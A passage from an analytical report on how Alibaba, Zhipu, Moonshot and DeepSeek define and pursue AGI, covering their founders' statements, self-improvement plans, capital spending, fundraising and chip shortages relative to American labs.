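But Alibaba was still pursuing superintelligence. Qwen 4 was already in training, and Wu said the company planned a model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. The largest version would have about four times as many as its flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). 李 described recursive self-improvement as Wu's concrete path to superintelligence, whereas in 2025 it had been part of a final stage still to come.

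Alibaba also claimed some early results. In a press release published by Vietnam Investment Review as *Alibaba targets 10 trillion parameters with next-generation Qwen 4 model* (2026), it said that Qwen 3.8 Max had spent a month designing experiments, checking data and diagnosing its own errors, and completed 33 rounds of improvement. An updated version then scored 45, up from 40, on the index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models.

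Accounts of the experiment differ on how much people helped. The press release called the runs "fully automated" and 李 wrote that humans took no part, but Khaleej Times reported that Wu spoke of progress with "limited human involvement". The higher score came partly from other training techniques, and Alibaba didn't say how many of the five points each method contributed. For self-improvement to give a company a growing lead, each version would have to be better than the last at improving the next one, and a single gain of five points doesn't show that. If the result holds up, though, it fits Liang's order of steps better than Wu's, because the model improved without first being connected to the physical world.

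Wu's language about work had softened too. In February 2025, he told investors that AGI might replace half of world GDP and that future models could supplant engineers and scientists. At the 2026 conference, he said that machine intelligence was not a substitute for human intelligence, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026). Machines would take on the heavy tasks and leave people their time and creativity. But his forecast was no more modest, since he also expected machines to do "99.9% of all Thinking", as quoted in Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip* (2026). The difference could be largely due to the audience, since investors wanted to hear how large the market might be, while the public might worry more about jobs.

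Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, gave the conference a more practical theme, "guiding AI from technological breakthroughs toward value creation", which would also suit an official promoting AI Plus. Alibaba also announced a new AI chip, which it called China's most powerful, as the United States tightened export controls. The controls give Alibaba a stake in the US-China rivalry whether or not its chief executive talks about it.

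Qwen's leadership changed in 2026. Lin Junyang headed the team at the time of the 2025 keynote and was still its technical lead in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). By September, Liu Dayiheng was in charge of Qwen's language models. He presented the plans for Qwen 4 to Qwen 5 and the work on self-improvement, the newspaper Jawa Pos reported in *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). Alibaba kept superintelligence as its goal after the change, which suggests that the goal did not depend on Lin.

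## Zhipu and Moonshot: what the two start-ups say they are building

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has set a higher standard for AGI than Liang Wenfeng or Eddie Wu, but he did so only in July 2026. Six months earlier, on the day Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, he had told staff that nobody, including Zhipu, could define AGI precisely or describe the technical route to it. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave no formal definition in his long interviews of 2024, but he came closer than the others to naming a date.

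### How Tang Jie arrived at a definition

In his listing-day letter of 8 January 2026, which 21st Century Business Herald published in slightly shortened form, Tang traced Zhipu's aim to the end of 2018, when he and his colleagues had designed a machine with a fast and a slow way of thinking, modelled on a psychological theory of the human mind. They founded Zhipu the next year to make machines think like people. Two days after the letter, Tang gave a keynote at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu held with Tsinghua University. He described the original hope there more modestly, as getting machines to think "even just a little bit, like humans", in ChinaTalk's translation.

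Zhipu's first large model, from 2020, had 10 billion parameters and attracted business customers, but Tang (唐) wrote that it was nowhere near AGI because it knew too little and couldn't reason. In *GLM*, lecture slides from about 2024, he conceded that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown Zhipu's research to be a generation behind.

Tang also admitted in the January letter that Zhipu had sometimes strayed from its pursuit of AGI in 2023 and 2024, distracted by quick income and passing excitement, and that DeepSeek's success woke it up. Liang had talked to Tang while starting DeepSeek in 2023, but Tang hadn't realised then how committed Liang was to AGI. Zhipu's renewed emphasis on AGI is therefore partly a response to a Chinese competitor.

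By May 2026 Tang was more specific about what would come next, calling long tasks the most likely breakthrough of the year in a post on X that NetEase carried in Chinese and English. He gave the example of a model that hunts for software flaws around the clock. In June he made a forecast about a much smaller goal than AGI, after someone asked online when Chinese models would match Fable, then one of Anthropic's strongest models. Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long, according to a headline on the financial site Wallstreetcn.

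### The sum of human intelligence

Tang addressed his letter of 11 July 2026, "The giant wave has arrived" (巨浪已来), to staff and to anyone who cares about the future of AI. The news outlet 36Kr obtained it the same day, and Wallstreetcn reprinted the full text. Tang defined AGI as the sum of all humanity's intelligence, not the intelligence of one genius. He added that AGI should be able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, and called this the only measure of whether anyone had reached the summit.

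These standards differ. Einstein produced relativity largely by himself, so a machine could meet the second standard by matching one exceptional physicist while falling well short of humanity's combined intelligence. Either standard is far harder to meet than matching people across nearly all mental work, since almost nobody could have discovered relativity. Tang therefore passes the first of the five tests, on seeking AGI in the strong sense. A company with such a high standard can also keep pursuing AGI long after its competitors announce that they have built it.

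The relativity test predates the letter. *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), 字母榜's commentary on the letter, notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said today's AI clearly could not derive general relativity from what people knew in Einstein's time.

Tang puts superintelligence beyond AGI, but his definition leaves little room between them, because an AI equal to all of humanity would already exceed any person. He explains how AGI could lead to superintelligence with an argument from a DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. Even if single models never get past the human level, the number of copies can keep growing. Tang writes that if the number grows tenfold each year, there will be 100 million copies after five years, which implies a starting point of 1,000. Because the copies freely share whatever they learn, they would together amount to a superintelligence.

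This argument implies that superintelligence needs computing power as well as ideas, which Tang accepts. He also expects AI to acquire a sense of self, then to touch on human emotion and eventually consciousness. He does not explain why each step should lead to the next, and Zhipu's plan does not depend on this prediction.

### What the "Touch High" plan would have to achieve

Tang said Zhipu would devote the next two years to what he called the "Touch High" (摸高) plan and would not seek short-term income from applications. The plan aims at "the next high ground" of AGI, so its two-year length is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* translated the plan's four lines of work as long horizon tasks, autonomous agent systems, fully self training and ultimate security governance.

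Tang wants a model that can work on one project for weeks, months or even years, learning and remembering as it goes. Given a goal such as designing a new cancer drug molecule, it should break the work into thousands of subtasks by itself. If a project has 1,000 subtasks that must all succeed, and errors are independent, a model that gets each subtask right 99% of the time will complete about one project in 23,000. At 99.9%, it will complete a little over a third. The model therefore has to notice and fix its mistakes as well as make fewer of them. To count as progress towards AGI, it would also have to do this in fields where it had little training, because a model that can program for a month without help may still be good only at programming.

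Zhipu's work so far is mostly in programming. Its technical paper *GLM-5* (February 2026) presented the model as a move from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and the AI writes it, to "agentic engineering", in which the AI carries out more of the project. GLM-5.2, released in June, can take in a million tokens (fragments of text) at once. The data company Databricks had more than 3,000 of its engineers do the same work with GLM-5.2 and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The results were similar, and each task cost US$1.28 with Zhipu's model and US$1.94 with Anthropic's, 字母榜 reported. This is good evidence that GLM-5.2 is useful to engineers, but it doesn't show what the model could do in a month without their supervision.

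Autonomous agent systems are groups of agents that work together without people. Tang used to talk about the one-person company, where one human directs many agents, but he now expects companies with no humans. Zhipu plans a "society" of thousands of agents with different skills and personalities, which would debate, check one another's code and share out computing power. As 字母榜 pointed out, the hard part is coordinating the agents, not increasing their number. The system has to decide which agent divides up the goal, which grants permissions and how to stop agents from reinforcing one another's errors. A fair test would give a group of agents and a single agent the same job and the same computing power, to see whether the extra agents add intelligence or only complexity.

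Tang wrote that three obstacles to such systems were already being overcome: memory, continual learning and a model's ability to judge its own work. He thinks very long inputs and document retrieval are coming close to memory, and frequent new versions of a model to continual learning. This is a surprising change from January, when he called continual learning the most challenging item on Zhipu's research agenda. A new version every few months is a poor substitute for continual learning because it gives every customer the same update, whereas Liang's new employee learns who Xiao Wang is in one particular office.

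In complete self-training, AI would write the code, prepare the data and train its successor. Zhipu wants to use self-play, in which AI systems set problems for one another, and to let a system rewrite its own code inside a sealed test environment. Tang expects this to use extra computing power but save people's time, which he considers scarcer. He also suspects foreign companies are planning clusters of one or two million chips for the same purpose.

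Self-play works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. Tang made a similar point in January when he criticised current training methods for relying on people to build each checkable environment. A model that trained itself to choose better experiments or write better legal advice would be much stronger evidence that the plan is leading towards AGI than higher scores in mathematics, because no program can simply mark such work right or wrong.

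Tang said that safety governance was the work he most wanted to stress. He wrote that Zhipu wants to build human ethics, social norms and the law into the values a model learns in training, and that it rejects safety filters added to a finished model. The company also plans to put resources "on the order of ten billion" (he named no currency) into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its decisions. He argued that work on superintelligence must advance together with work on superalignment, which means keeping smarter-than-human AI under human direction. He has gone further on this subject than Liang or Wu.

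Tang counts safety as part of the route because he thinks people will not allow a technology this powerful to survive without it, though better safety doesn't by itself make a model more intelligent. To show progress, Zhipu's researchers would have to predict a failure by looking inside a model, ideally a failure that somebody else had planted. The self-training work will make this harder, because a system that rewrites itself may discard the parts that researchers have learned to read.

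Zhipu's openness makes it harder still. As 字母榜 recalled, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the US Senate in July 2023 that open models were dangerous because a developer can't take them back. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model and weaken the values Zhipu put into it. Tang believes that real safety comes from shared development and public scrutiny. He is right that outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly, but that helps less if they find a serious fault after thousands of people have downloaded it. He didn't say whether Zhipu would publish a model that could train its own successor.

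### What Zhipu told its shareholders

Two days before the letter, Zhipu announced a sale of new shares to raise about HK$31.4 billion. Misleading investors in such an announcement can have legal consequences, so a company has reason to word it more carefully than its founder words a letter to staff. Zhipu gave three uses for the money, all of which it intends to spend by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜:

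1. core research and computing infrastructure;
2. commercial expansion and acquisitions;
3. working capital and a better capital structure.

The first fits the Touch High plan, but the second fits less well with Tang's promise not to chase short-term income. None of the three headings mentions AGI or safety, though either could come under research. If Tang's "ten billion" for interpretability is in yuan or Hong Kong dollars, it would take about a third of the total, a large share for an item without its own heading.

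A careful lawyer would leave AGI out, because shareholders can check whether Zhipu has built a data centre but not whether it has come closer to a machine that could discover relativity. The omission therefore doesn't show that Tang was insincere. The term appears more freely in descriptions that carry no such legal liability. On listing day Tang called Zhipu the world's first listed large-model company. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) called it the first listed company centred on AGI.

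Tang's letter was also useful to the company in the stock market. Restrictions on selling the first batch of Zhipu's shares had just expired, and National Business Daily noted that the same was happening at MiniMax, another newly listed developer. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had published his own letter a day before Tang's, promising to take no pay until the company achieved AGI. On the next trading day, MiniMax's shares fell 17% and Zhipu's closed almost flat, according to *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026). Both founders had promised AGI, so the promise doesn't explain why Zhipu's shares did better.

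Zhipu can dismiss short-term income more easily because it already has some. In January Tang said that sales from online access to its models had reached an annual rate of more than 500 million yuan, 25 times the rate ten months earlier. By March the figure was 1.7 billion yuan, according to Wallstreetcn. Tang also wrote in January that only theories, technologies or products people actually use can become important achievements on the way to AGI. Together, the two letters suggest that Zhipu will keep selling what its research produces and avoid building products for their own sake, which is close to Liang's policy at DeepSeek.

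### "The only meaningful thing to do"

Yang's best-known remark about AGI comes from an interview with Zhang Xiaojun that Tencent News published on 29 February 2024. Zhang asked whether Moonshot, like the rest of the Chinese industry, had turned from AGI to commercial uses during 2023. Yang answered that of course he wanted to build AGI, and called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" (translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*).

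In his next sentence he said that this didn't mean Moonshot wasn't working on applications, which he regarded as both a means to AGI and a purpose of it. The remark makes him sound less interested in business than he was if it is quoted alone. Yang was also saying what was worth working on during those ten years, not predicting that AGI would take until 2034.

He was a little more restrained in a podcast from about the same period, where he said AGI "could be the most valuable endeavor of the next decade", according to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*. There he attributed the stronger view, that nothing else is worth doing, to the people on his team.

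### Yang's argument from scale

Yang set out his technical reasoning most fully in an interview with Overseas Unicorn, dated 21 February 2024 and translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He argued that scaling, which means giving a model more computing power and more data, was the only thing that had really worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. But he said scaling helps only if the model's design is general enough. For example, BERT, the most popular language model of 2019, could never have written an article, even if it had been made much larger.

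He divided AGI technology into three layers. The bottom layer is training ever larger models to predict the next piece of text. Every company has it, but he thought OpenAI was ahead there because it had invested for longer.

The middle layer is two unsolved problems. The first is to represent anything in a single form, as a computer represents everything in ones and zeros. A language model can handle a book, but it does poorly with a three-dimensional scene or the whole contents of a hard drive. The second is to keep AI improving after human-made data runs out. Yang compared AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to work with the data cable unplugged.

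The top layer holds abilities such as planning, acting as an agent and working with long context, which means processing a large amount of text at once. Yang expected companies to differ most here, and Moonshot had focused on long context from its first weeks. He claimed that every problem is a long-context problem. In his account, the language methods of a decade earlier could process about five words at once, later ones a few dozen, and the first transformers (the design behind today's language models) several thousand. Moonshot had reached hundreds of thousands. He said that a context of a billion tokens would solve today's problems.

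A billion tokens is perhaps 750 million English words, which would take a person about 17 years to read at eight hours a day. A model with a context that long could hold every message a company had ever sent, so Yang's long context and Liang's continual learning partly address the same problem. Yang wanted to leave the model unchanged and put the whole record in its context, whereas Liang wants the model itself to keep learning. Yang expected fine-tuning, which means retraining a model for a particular use, to disappear.

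Yang's method is simpler and already works for facts. It is less convincing for skills, since a medical student can't perform surgery just by consulting textbooks. Yang acknowledged that a long context is of little use unless the model also reasons accurately about the text in it.

The middle layer remains the weak point. Yang said models could already generate their own data in mathematics and programming but that nobody had a complete solution for general problems. Tang described almost the same limit two years later.

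### Dates, costs and competitors

In the Tencent interview Yang gave himself "two to three years, possibly faster" to reach both middle-layer milestones. He also predicted that in three years the world would have "some degree of AGI", with AI able to do many of the things people did then, perhaps better. That points to early 2027. He therefore passed the second test, on timing, more clearly than Liang, Wu or Tang has. But "some degree" is vague enough that he could reasonably say today's programming agents already qualify.

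The two English translations of the Overseas Unicorn interview differ on what Yang thought AGI would cost. ChinaTalk gives tens of billions of dollars, while *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* gives hundreds of billions. Yang's reasoning supports the lower figure. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at tens of millions of dollars and said AGI would need two or three orders of magnitude more, which comes to tens of billions at most. The confusion may come from the Chinese word for ten billion, which is literally "a hundred hundred-millions".

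Yang did not think whoever came second would be shut out for good. He expected the leading companies to keep an advantage for about five years, but thought that in 50 years AGI would be as ordinary as electricity. He said a lead of six months or more was worth having, though in the long run everyone could reach the same level. He therefore fails the third test and also the fourth, on rivalry with America. The competitor he talked about was OpenAI, and when Zhang asked whether he wanted to build a Chinese OpenAI, he replied, "We don't want to do 'China's' anything." He thought a company confined to one country's market could not last as an AGI developer.

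### Moonshot after 2024

Yang's goals have changed less than his business plan. In early 2024 he argued that a company that doesn't care enough about its users may never reach AGI, because he expected user data to become more valuable than further increases in model size. He wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's technological idealism with ByteDance's commercial sense. By the end of that year, according to AI Proem, he had cut back the consumer business and moved resources to model development. The change supports his claim that AGI came first, but it also means he gave up, at least for a time, one of his main arguments about how to reach it.

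He also became more favourable to open models. In the 2024 interview he thought open-source models were at a disadvantage in gathering data because their users were scattered. In the podcast he said that a few people would control AGI if it were handled badly, and that open source would help prevent this. Moonshot published Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025.

Yang has also become more willing to question the basic design of models. In 2024 he saw no major problem with the transformer. In a later interview at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, he said Moonshot was exploring ways to overhaul the core architecture of large models, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. The interview followed Musk's praise for "attention residuals", a Moonshot technique that changes how information passes between a model's layers.

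By the time of Kimi K3 in 2026, agents were getting much of the attention that long context once had. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a digest of a 90-minute interview with him, is mainly about how to build agents. It also mentions that a year earlier he had compared running the company to climbing an unknown snowy mountain in the dark. He had used a similar image in February 2024, of driving towards a range of snow-capped mountains without knowing what was inside it.

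### Where the two founders differ

Tang also writes about mountains, but unlike Yang's, his have a summit. He told staff in July that "anything short of the summit is failure." Each man's image matches his definition of AGI. Tang defines it as a fixed point at the limit of human intelligence, which a machine has either reached or not. Yang sees it as a matter of degree, so some of it can arrive by 2027 and the rest later.

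This makes their forecasts hard to compare. Tang has given no date, and at AGI-Next he said AGI needs long and sustained investment. He may expect what Yang calls "some degree of AGI" as soon as Yang does, but call it something else. Like Wu, Tang passes the second test only loosely.

The two companies' approaches have become more alike. Both now work on agents and new model designs, and both expect AI eventually to improve itself without human data. They still differ, mostly in emphasis, since Yang reasons from scale and Tang from how people think. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said that the main constraint on AI shifts over time between algorithms, data and computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*.

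Tang comes closer than Yang to describing AI development as a race. He wrote that speed matters most in the age of large models because fast iteration opens a generation gap, and that whoever first raises the limit of intelligence by an inch can redefine what every industry can do. He also wanted Zhipu's work to serve national strategy and guard national security, whereas Yang refused to build "China's" version of anything.

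Even so, Tang doesn't clearly pass the third or fourth test. He named no country as the rival, though he cited foreign companies' clusters and models as reasons for urgency. In the same letter he promised to make Zhipu's most advanced work as open as possible, and said that a true climber turns the mountain into a road. That fits badly with a belief that the winner takes all. Tang may think, much as Yang and Liang do, that being early brings large but temporary gains.

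### Companies that want something else

Not everyone in the Chinese industry shares these founders' views. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, told the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, and he has urged developers to concentrate on applications. Baidu still trains its own large models, so a company can compete in building them without sharing Yang's timetable.

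Investors once grouped 01.AI, the start-up of the investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, with Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax among the "six little tigers" of Chinese AI. In January 2025 Lee said 01.AI would stop trying to train the very largest models, and by March it was selling businesses a platform that ran on DeepSeek's models. A year later a Chinese financial newspaper still described AGI as the tigers' long-term goal, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI獨角獸重押 通用型AI兵家必爭*, but noted that their paths had diverged, citing a medical model from Baichuan, another of the six, as one example. If a company has stopped competing to build the most capable general models, as 01.AI has, its long-term goal of AGI depends largely on somebody else reaching it first.

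## Whether the companies behave as if in a race

The founders say plainly that they want AGI, but they seldom name a rival or a date, and speeches are easy to make. How their companies use scarce chips and new money is better evidence of whether they are racing. Their senior people's answers to direct questions about the Americans also help.

### What the laboratories think of their chances

At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, moderator Li Guangmi asked how likely the world's leading AI company was to be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20% and called that optimistic, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that he put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing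 OpenAI or Anthropic at less than 20%.

The Decoder reported that Tang Jie of Zhipu warned the gap might be widening, even though China's open models made it seem to be narrowing. Geopolitechs summarized him more mildly, as saying the gap "may not have narrowed". Yao Shunyu of Tencent was much more hopeful. He thought it "highly likely" that a Chinese company would lead, because Chinese companies had also started late in electric vehicles and then outdone those they learned from. But he said China would first have to solve its shortage of computing power and of the lithography machines that make advanced chips. When Li asked which company would probably lead the next approach to AI, Yao named OpenAI.

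Yao's optimism is therefore about overtaking from behind, which fits badly with a belief that arriving first is decisive.

Lin's low odds can't explain restraint by themselves, because how hard a company should try also depends on the prize. If the winner gained US$5 trillion and everyone else got nothing, a 20% chance would be worth US$1 trillion, which would justify far more spending than any Chinese company has attempted. Lin's attitude to losing explains more. He said he cared about "value, not rankings" and was content not to be the best in the world if his models solved real problems. He probably wouldn't have said this if he thought the runner-up got nothing.

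The discussion is weaker evidence on whether these companies see America as the rival to beat, because Li's question introduced the comparison. Tang sounded the most competitive without prompting, saying that he expected a new approach to emerge in 2026 and that Zhipu was working hard to lead it. Lin also gave his odds in January, and he might give a higher figure today. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to set off a sell-off in technology shares, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026).

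### DeepSeek's aim of a smaller lag

Liang Wenfeng gave investors figures for the same gap in May. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, which relied on minutes of the meeting, DeepSeek believes it trails the leading American companies by about 12 to 18 months and wants to cut the lag to between three and six months. It has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and says it has achieved comparable results with around one-twentieth of its rivals' computing power. Dinheiro Vivo, a Portuguese business site, published the same figures but took them from Yicai, so Yicai's report is the only source, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

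If the one-twentieth figure compares the chips each side owns, a leading American laboratory would have the equivalent of about 400,000. If it compares the computing used for particular models, it can't show how many chips the American laboratory has. Most of DeepSeek's hardware had arrived in the two months before the report, so the company probably trained V4, released in April, on considerably less hardware.

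The target would require a very fast pace. If DeepSeek starts 15 months behind the Americans and wants to be four and a half months behind a year later, it would have to cover 22 and a half months of American progress in 12 months. A company that didn't care how it compared with the Americans would have no reason to set such a target, so the target is some evidence that DeepSeek treats them as the standard to meet.

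But a company that hits this target is still second. If Liang thought the first company to build AGI would shut out the rest, finishing three months behind would be hardly better than finishing 15 months behind. The target makes more sense for a company that expects to keep selling good models and learning from whoever is ahead, which fits his belief that leads in AI don't last. It could also be a realistic first step, if DeepSeek aims to take the lead once it has the hardware. According to The Standard, Liang told investors that the main gap with the United States was in resources rather than know-how, and that DeepSeek planned to build its own large computing clusters.

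### Alibaba's spending and that of four American companies

Alibaba publishes its capital spending, which makes it the easiest of the four Chinese companies to compare with American ones. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on AI and cloud infrastructure, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. That is about 127 billion yuan a year, or US$17.5 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of about US$725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. On these figures, the four American companies together would spend about 41 times Alibaba's annual average.

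That ratio compares four American companies' plans for 2026 with one Alibaba plan from early 2025. The American companies would spend an average of about US$181 billion each, ten times Alibaba's figure. Alibaba has also sped up its spending. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reported that it spent 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. That is nearly as much in six months as the original plan implied for a year. At that pace, Alibaba would spend about US$35 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the American average.

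Amazon also later raised its spending plan to about US$220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet raised its plan to between US$195 billion and US$205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, so a fifth slightly overstates Alibaba's spending relative to theirs. Not all of Alibaba's increase in spending buys more computing. Alibaba attributed its 60% year-on-year increase in the September quarter partly to higher prices for chip components and the timing of its orders, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

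The comparison is good evidence that each American company can give its researchers and customers several times as much computing as Alibaba can. It is poor evidence of what the companies intend, since much of the computing is for rent and Alibaba couldn't match an American budget whatever it believed.

Alibaba's spending relative to its income is better evidence of its priorities. Its operations generated 15.7 billion yuan in cash in the September quarter, less than a third of its capital spending, according to HK01's *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*. In the June quarter its capital spending rose 75% while profit fell 76%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In August it launched a US$10 billion share sale to pay for computing infrastructure and data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates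 on AI cloud growth*. A company in a race might well spend beyond its income like this, but so might one that expects a good return. Wu has said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years, a calculation that doesn't require AGI.

Wu's remarks to analysts on 19 November fit the commercial explanation better. He said changing policies on computing power in many parts of the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term target for computing capacity, and its total investment with it. In September the company had set that target at more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. He expected spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive after that. Toby Xu, the finance chief, promised "disciplined investments" with a focus on the return on capital, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*.

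New export controls may force part of any cut to Alibaba's target, so a lower target wouldn't show that Wu had lost interest in superintelligence. The promise of positive cash flow is more revealing, because someone who thought that coming second meant a permanent loss would probably keep spending for as long as lenders and shareholders allowed.

Alibaba's sales target doesn't seem to assume that AGI will have arrived by the 2031 financial year. Wu still aims for US$100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers that year, which is less than a thousandth of the world's present economic output. He has said AGI could influence or replace half of that output. The target is only suggestive, since listed companies prefer targets they can meet and competition might leave cloud providers with a small share of the gains from AGI.

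### What the three start-ups have raised

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have no e-commerce profits, so they have to raise money before they can buy much computing. They did so quickly in 2026. In January, Zhipu and MiniMax together raised just over US$1 billion by listing in Hong Kong. In September, Zhipu alone raised US$5 billion between a Friday and a Sunday (Business Standard, *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales*, 2026), only two months after it had launched another share sale (Cao, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, 2026).

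DeepSeek's first funding round was seven times larger than the other start-ups' joint listing (the round is described in The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*). Its second was twice as large as the first, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. In June, Moonshot was seeking US$2 billion in its third round in six months, by Dina's (2026) count in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*. It had closed its last private round by early October, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

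| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | May to June | Over 50 billion yuan (US$7.4 billion) | About 20 billion yuan came from Liang | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek | October | About 100 billion yuan (US$15 billion) | Target first set at 50 billion yuan | The Straits Times |
| Zhipu | July | HK$31.4 billion (US$4 billion) | Sale of new shares | Cao; Business Standard |
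| Zhipu | September | US$5 billion | US$2 billion in shares, US$3 billion in convertible bonds | Business Standard |
| Moonshot | July | US$3.5 billion | Valuation of US$35 billion | *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* |
| Moonshot | By early October | Not disclosed | Valuation of about US$50 billion | The Straits Times |

The 45.2 billion in the headline about Moonshot's July round is in Singapore dollars. Another report gives a valuation of US$31.5 billion for that round, which probably excludes the US$3.5 billion investors put in. The figure for DeepSeek's second round is a little higher in Chinese press reports than in the table.

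The disclosed amounts add up to about US$35 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than US$100 billion over their lifetimes, so the three start-ups' combined fundraising in 2026 is at most about a third of either American company's total. The gap is still wide, but much narrower than when Transformer compared the two countries' investment in May.

How the companies use the money is more informative than how much they raised. Zhipu told the Hong Kong exchange that about 60% of its September proceeds would fund its next models and its "Fully Self Training" system, the part of its Touch High plan in which AI trains its own successor. The wording of Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance* shows that this 60% must also pay for the computing that serves customers. Even so, Zhipu named self-training in a formal filing, which it had not done when it listed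 uses for the July money.

The bonds also carry a risk because they fall due in September 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, but if the share price stays below that, they will want their money back, and Zhipu would have to repay about 20 billion yuan within a year of borrowing it. A company that expected to need a decade of research would be unwise to finance itself this way. But the bonds pay no interest, and Zhipu may simply have borrowed cheaply while investors were eager to lend.

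### Chips, capital or belief

Chinese companies still spend far less than the leading American ones. They may lack the chips or the money, or they may not believe in AGI enough to spend more.

Until mid-2026, a shortage of money was a reasonable explanation for the start-ups' behaviour. It is much less convincing now that investors have offered some of them more than they asked for. DeepSeek raised its target at least twice during its second round, and Moonshot took in US$3.5 billion after seeking between US$1 billion and US$2 billion. The start-ups still can't raise money on the scale of American companies, however. Moonshot is worth about US$50 billion, so it could hardly raise US$100 billion. Recent private trading valued OpenAI at about US$954 billion and Anthropic at US$1.32 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*. Alibaba's shares fell by about 40% during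 2026, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by selling new ones.

The evidence for a shortage of chips is stronger. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) estimated that the United States had more than 70% of the world's deployed computing power for AI. At AGI-Next, Lin put the American advantage in computing power at between ten and 100 times. Alibaba now expects export rules to slow its cloud business in 2027. A White House official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, Moonshot wanted computing power badly enough to risk American penalties.

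Chinese companies have also kept building larger models despite the shortage. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported a broad move in China to models with more than a trillion parameters that can run entirely on Chinese chips. This suggests that the companies would use more computing power if they had it. But they had a reason other than AGI to build such models. In June, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its best models because of new American export controls, and a Chinese company that depended on foreign AI could have lost it overnight.

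Part of the shortage goes back to earlier doubts about large models. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what kind of model they should plan for, because a new chip takes about three years. He didn't dare to commit to an answer. It turned out to be the transformer, the design that models already used, and he regrets not having pushed harder. If Alibaba had been more confident in large models then, it might have had more suitable chips of its own by 2024. Lack of chips and lack of belief are therefore not true alternatives as explanations, since doubts several years ago can contribute to a shortage today.

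Yao said Chinese researchers prefer work already shown to be possible, and that far less money goes into uncertain subjects such as long-term memory and continual learning. Liang's route to AGI depends on continual learning. If Yao is right, DeepSeek is unusual, and most of the industry is investing in steps that Liang considers complete.

The best way to separate these explanations is to look at how each company divides its chips between customers and research. Lin said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that serving customers already used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into the next generation of research. DeepSeek put research first in early 2025, when it would have been happy to stop maintaining its suddenly popular chatbot. Both companies were short of chips, so the shortage can't explain the difference. Alibaba is a cloud company,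 which almost has to put its customers first.

Lack of chips therefore explains much of the gap with America, and lack of money explains less of it than it used to. Lack of belief in AGI reasonably explains the behavior of much of the industry, and of the investors who used to avoid AGI, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek's well.

### AGI talk as marketing

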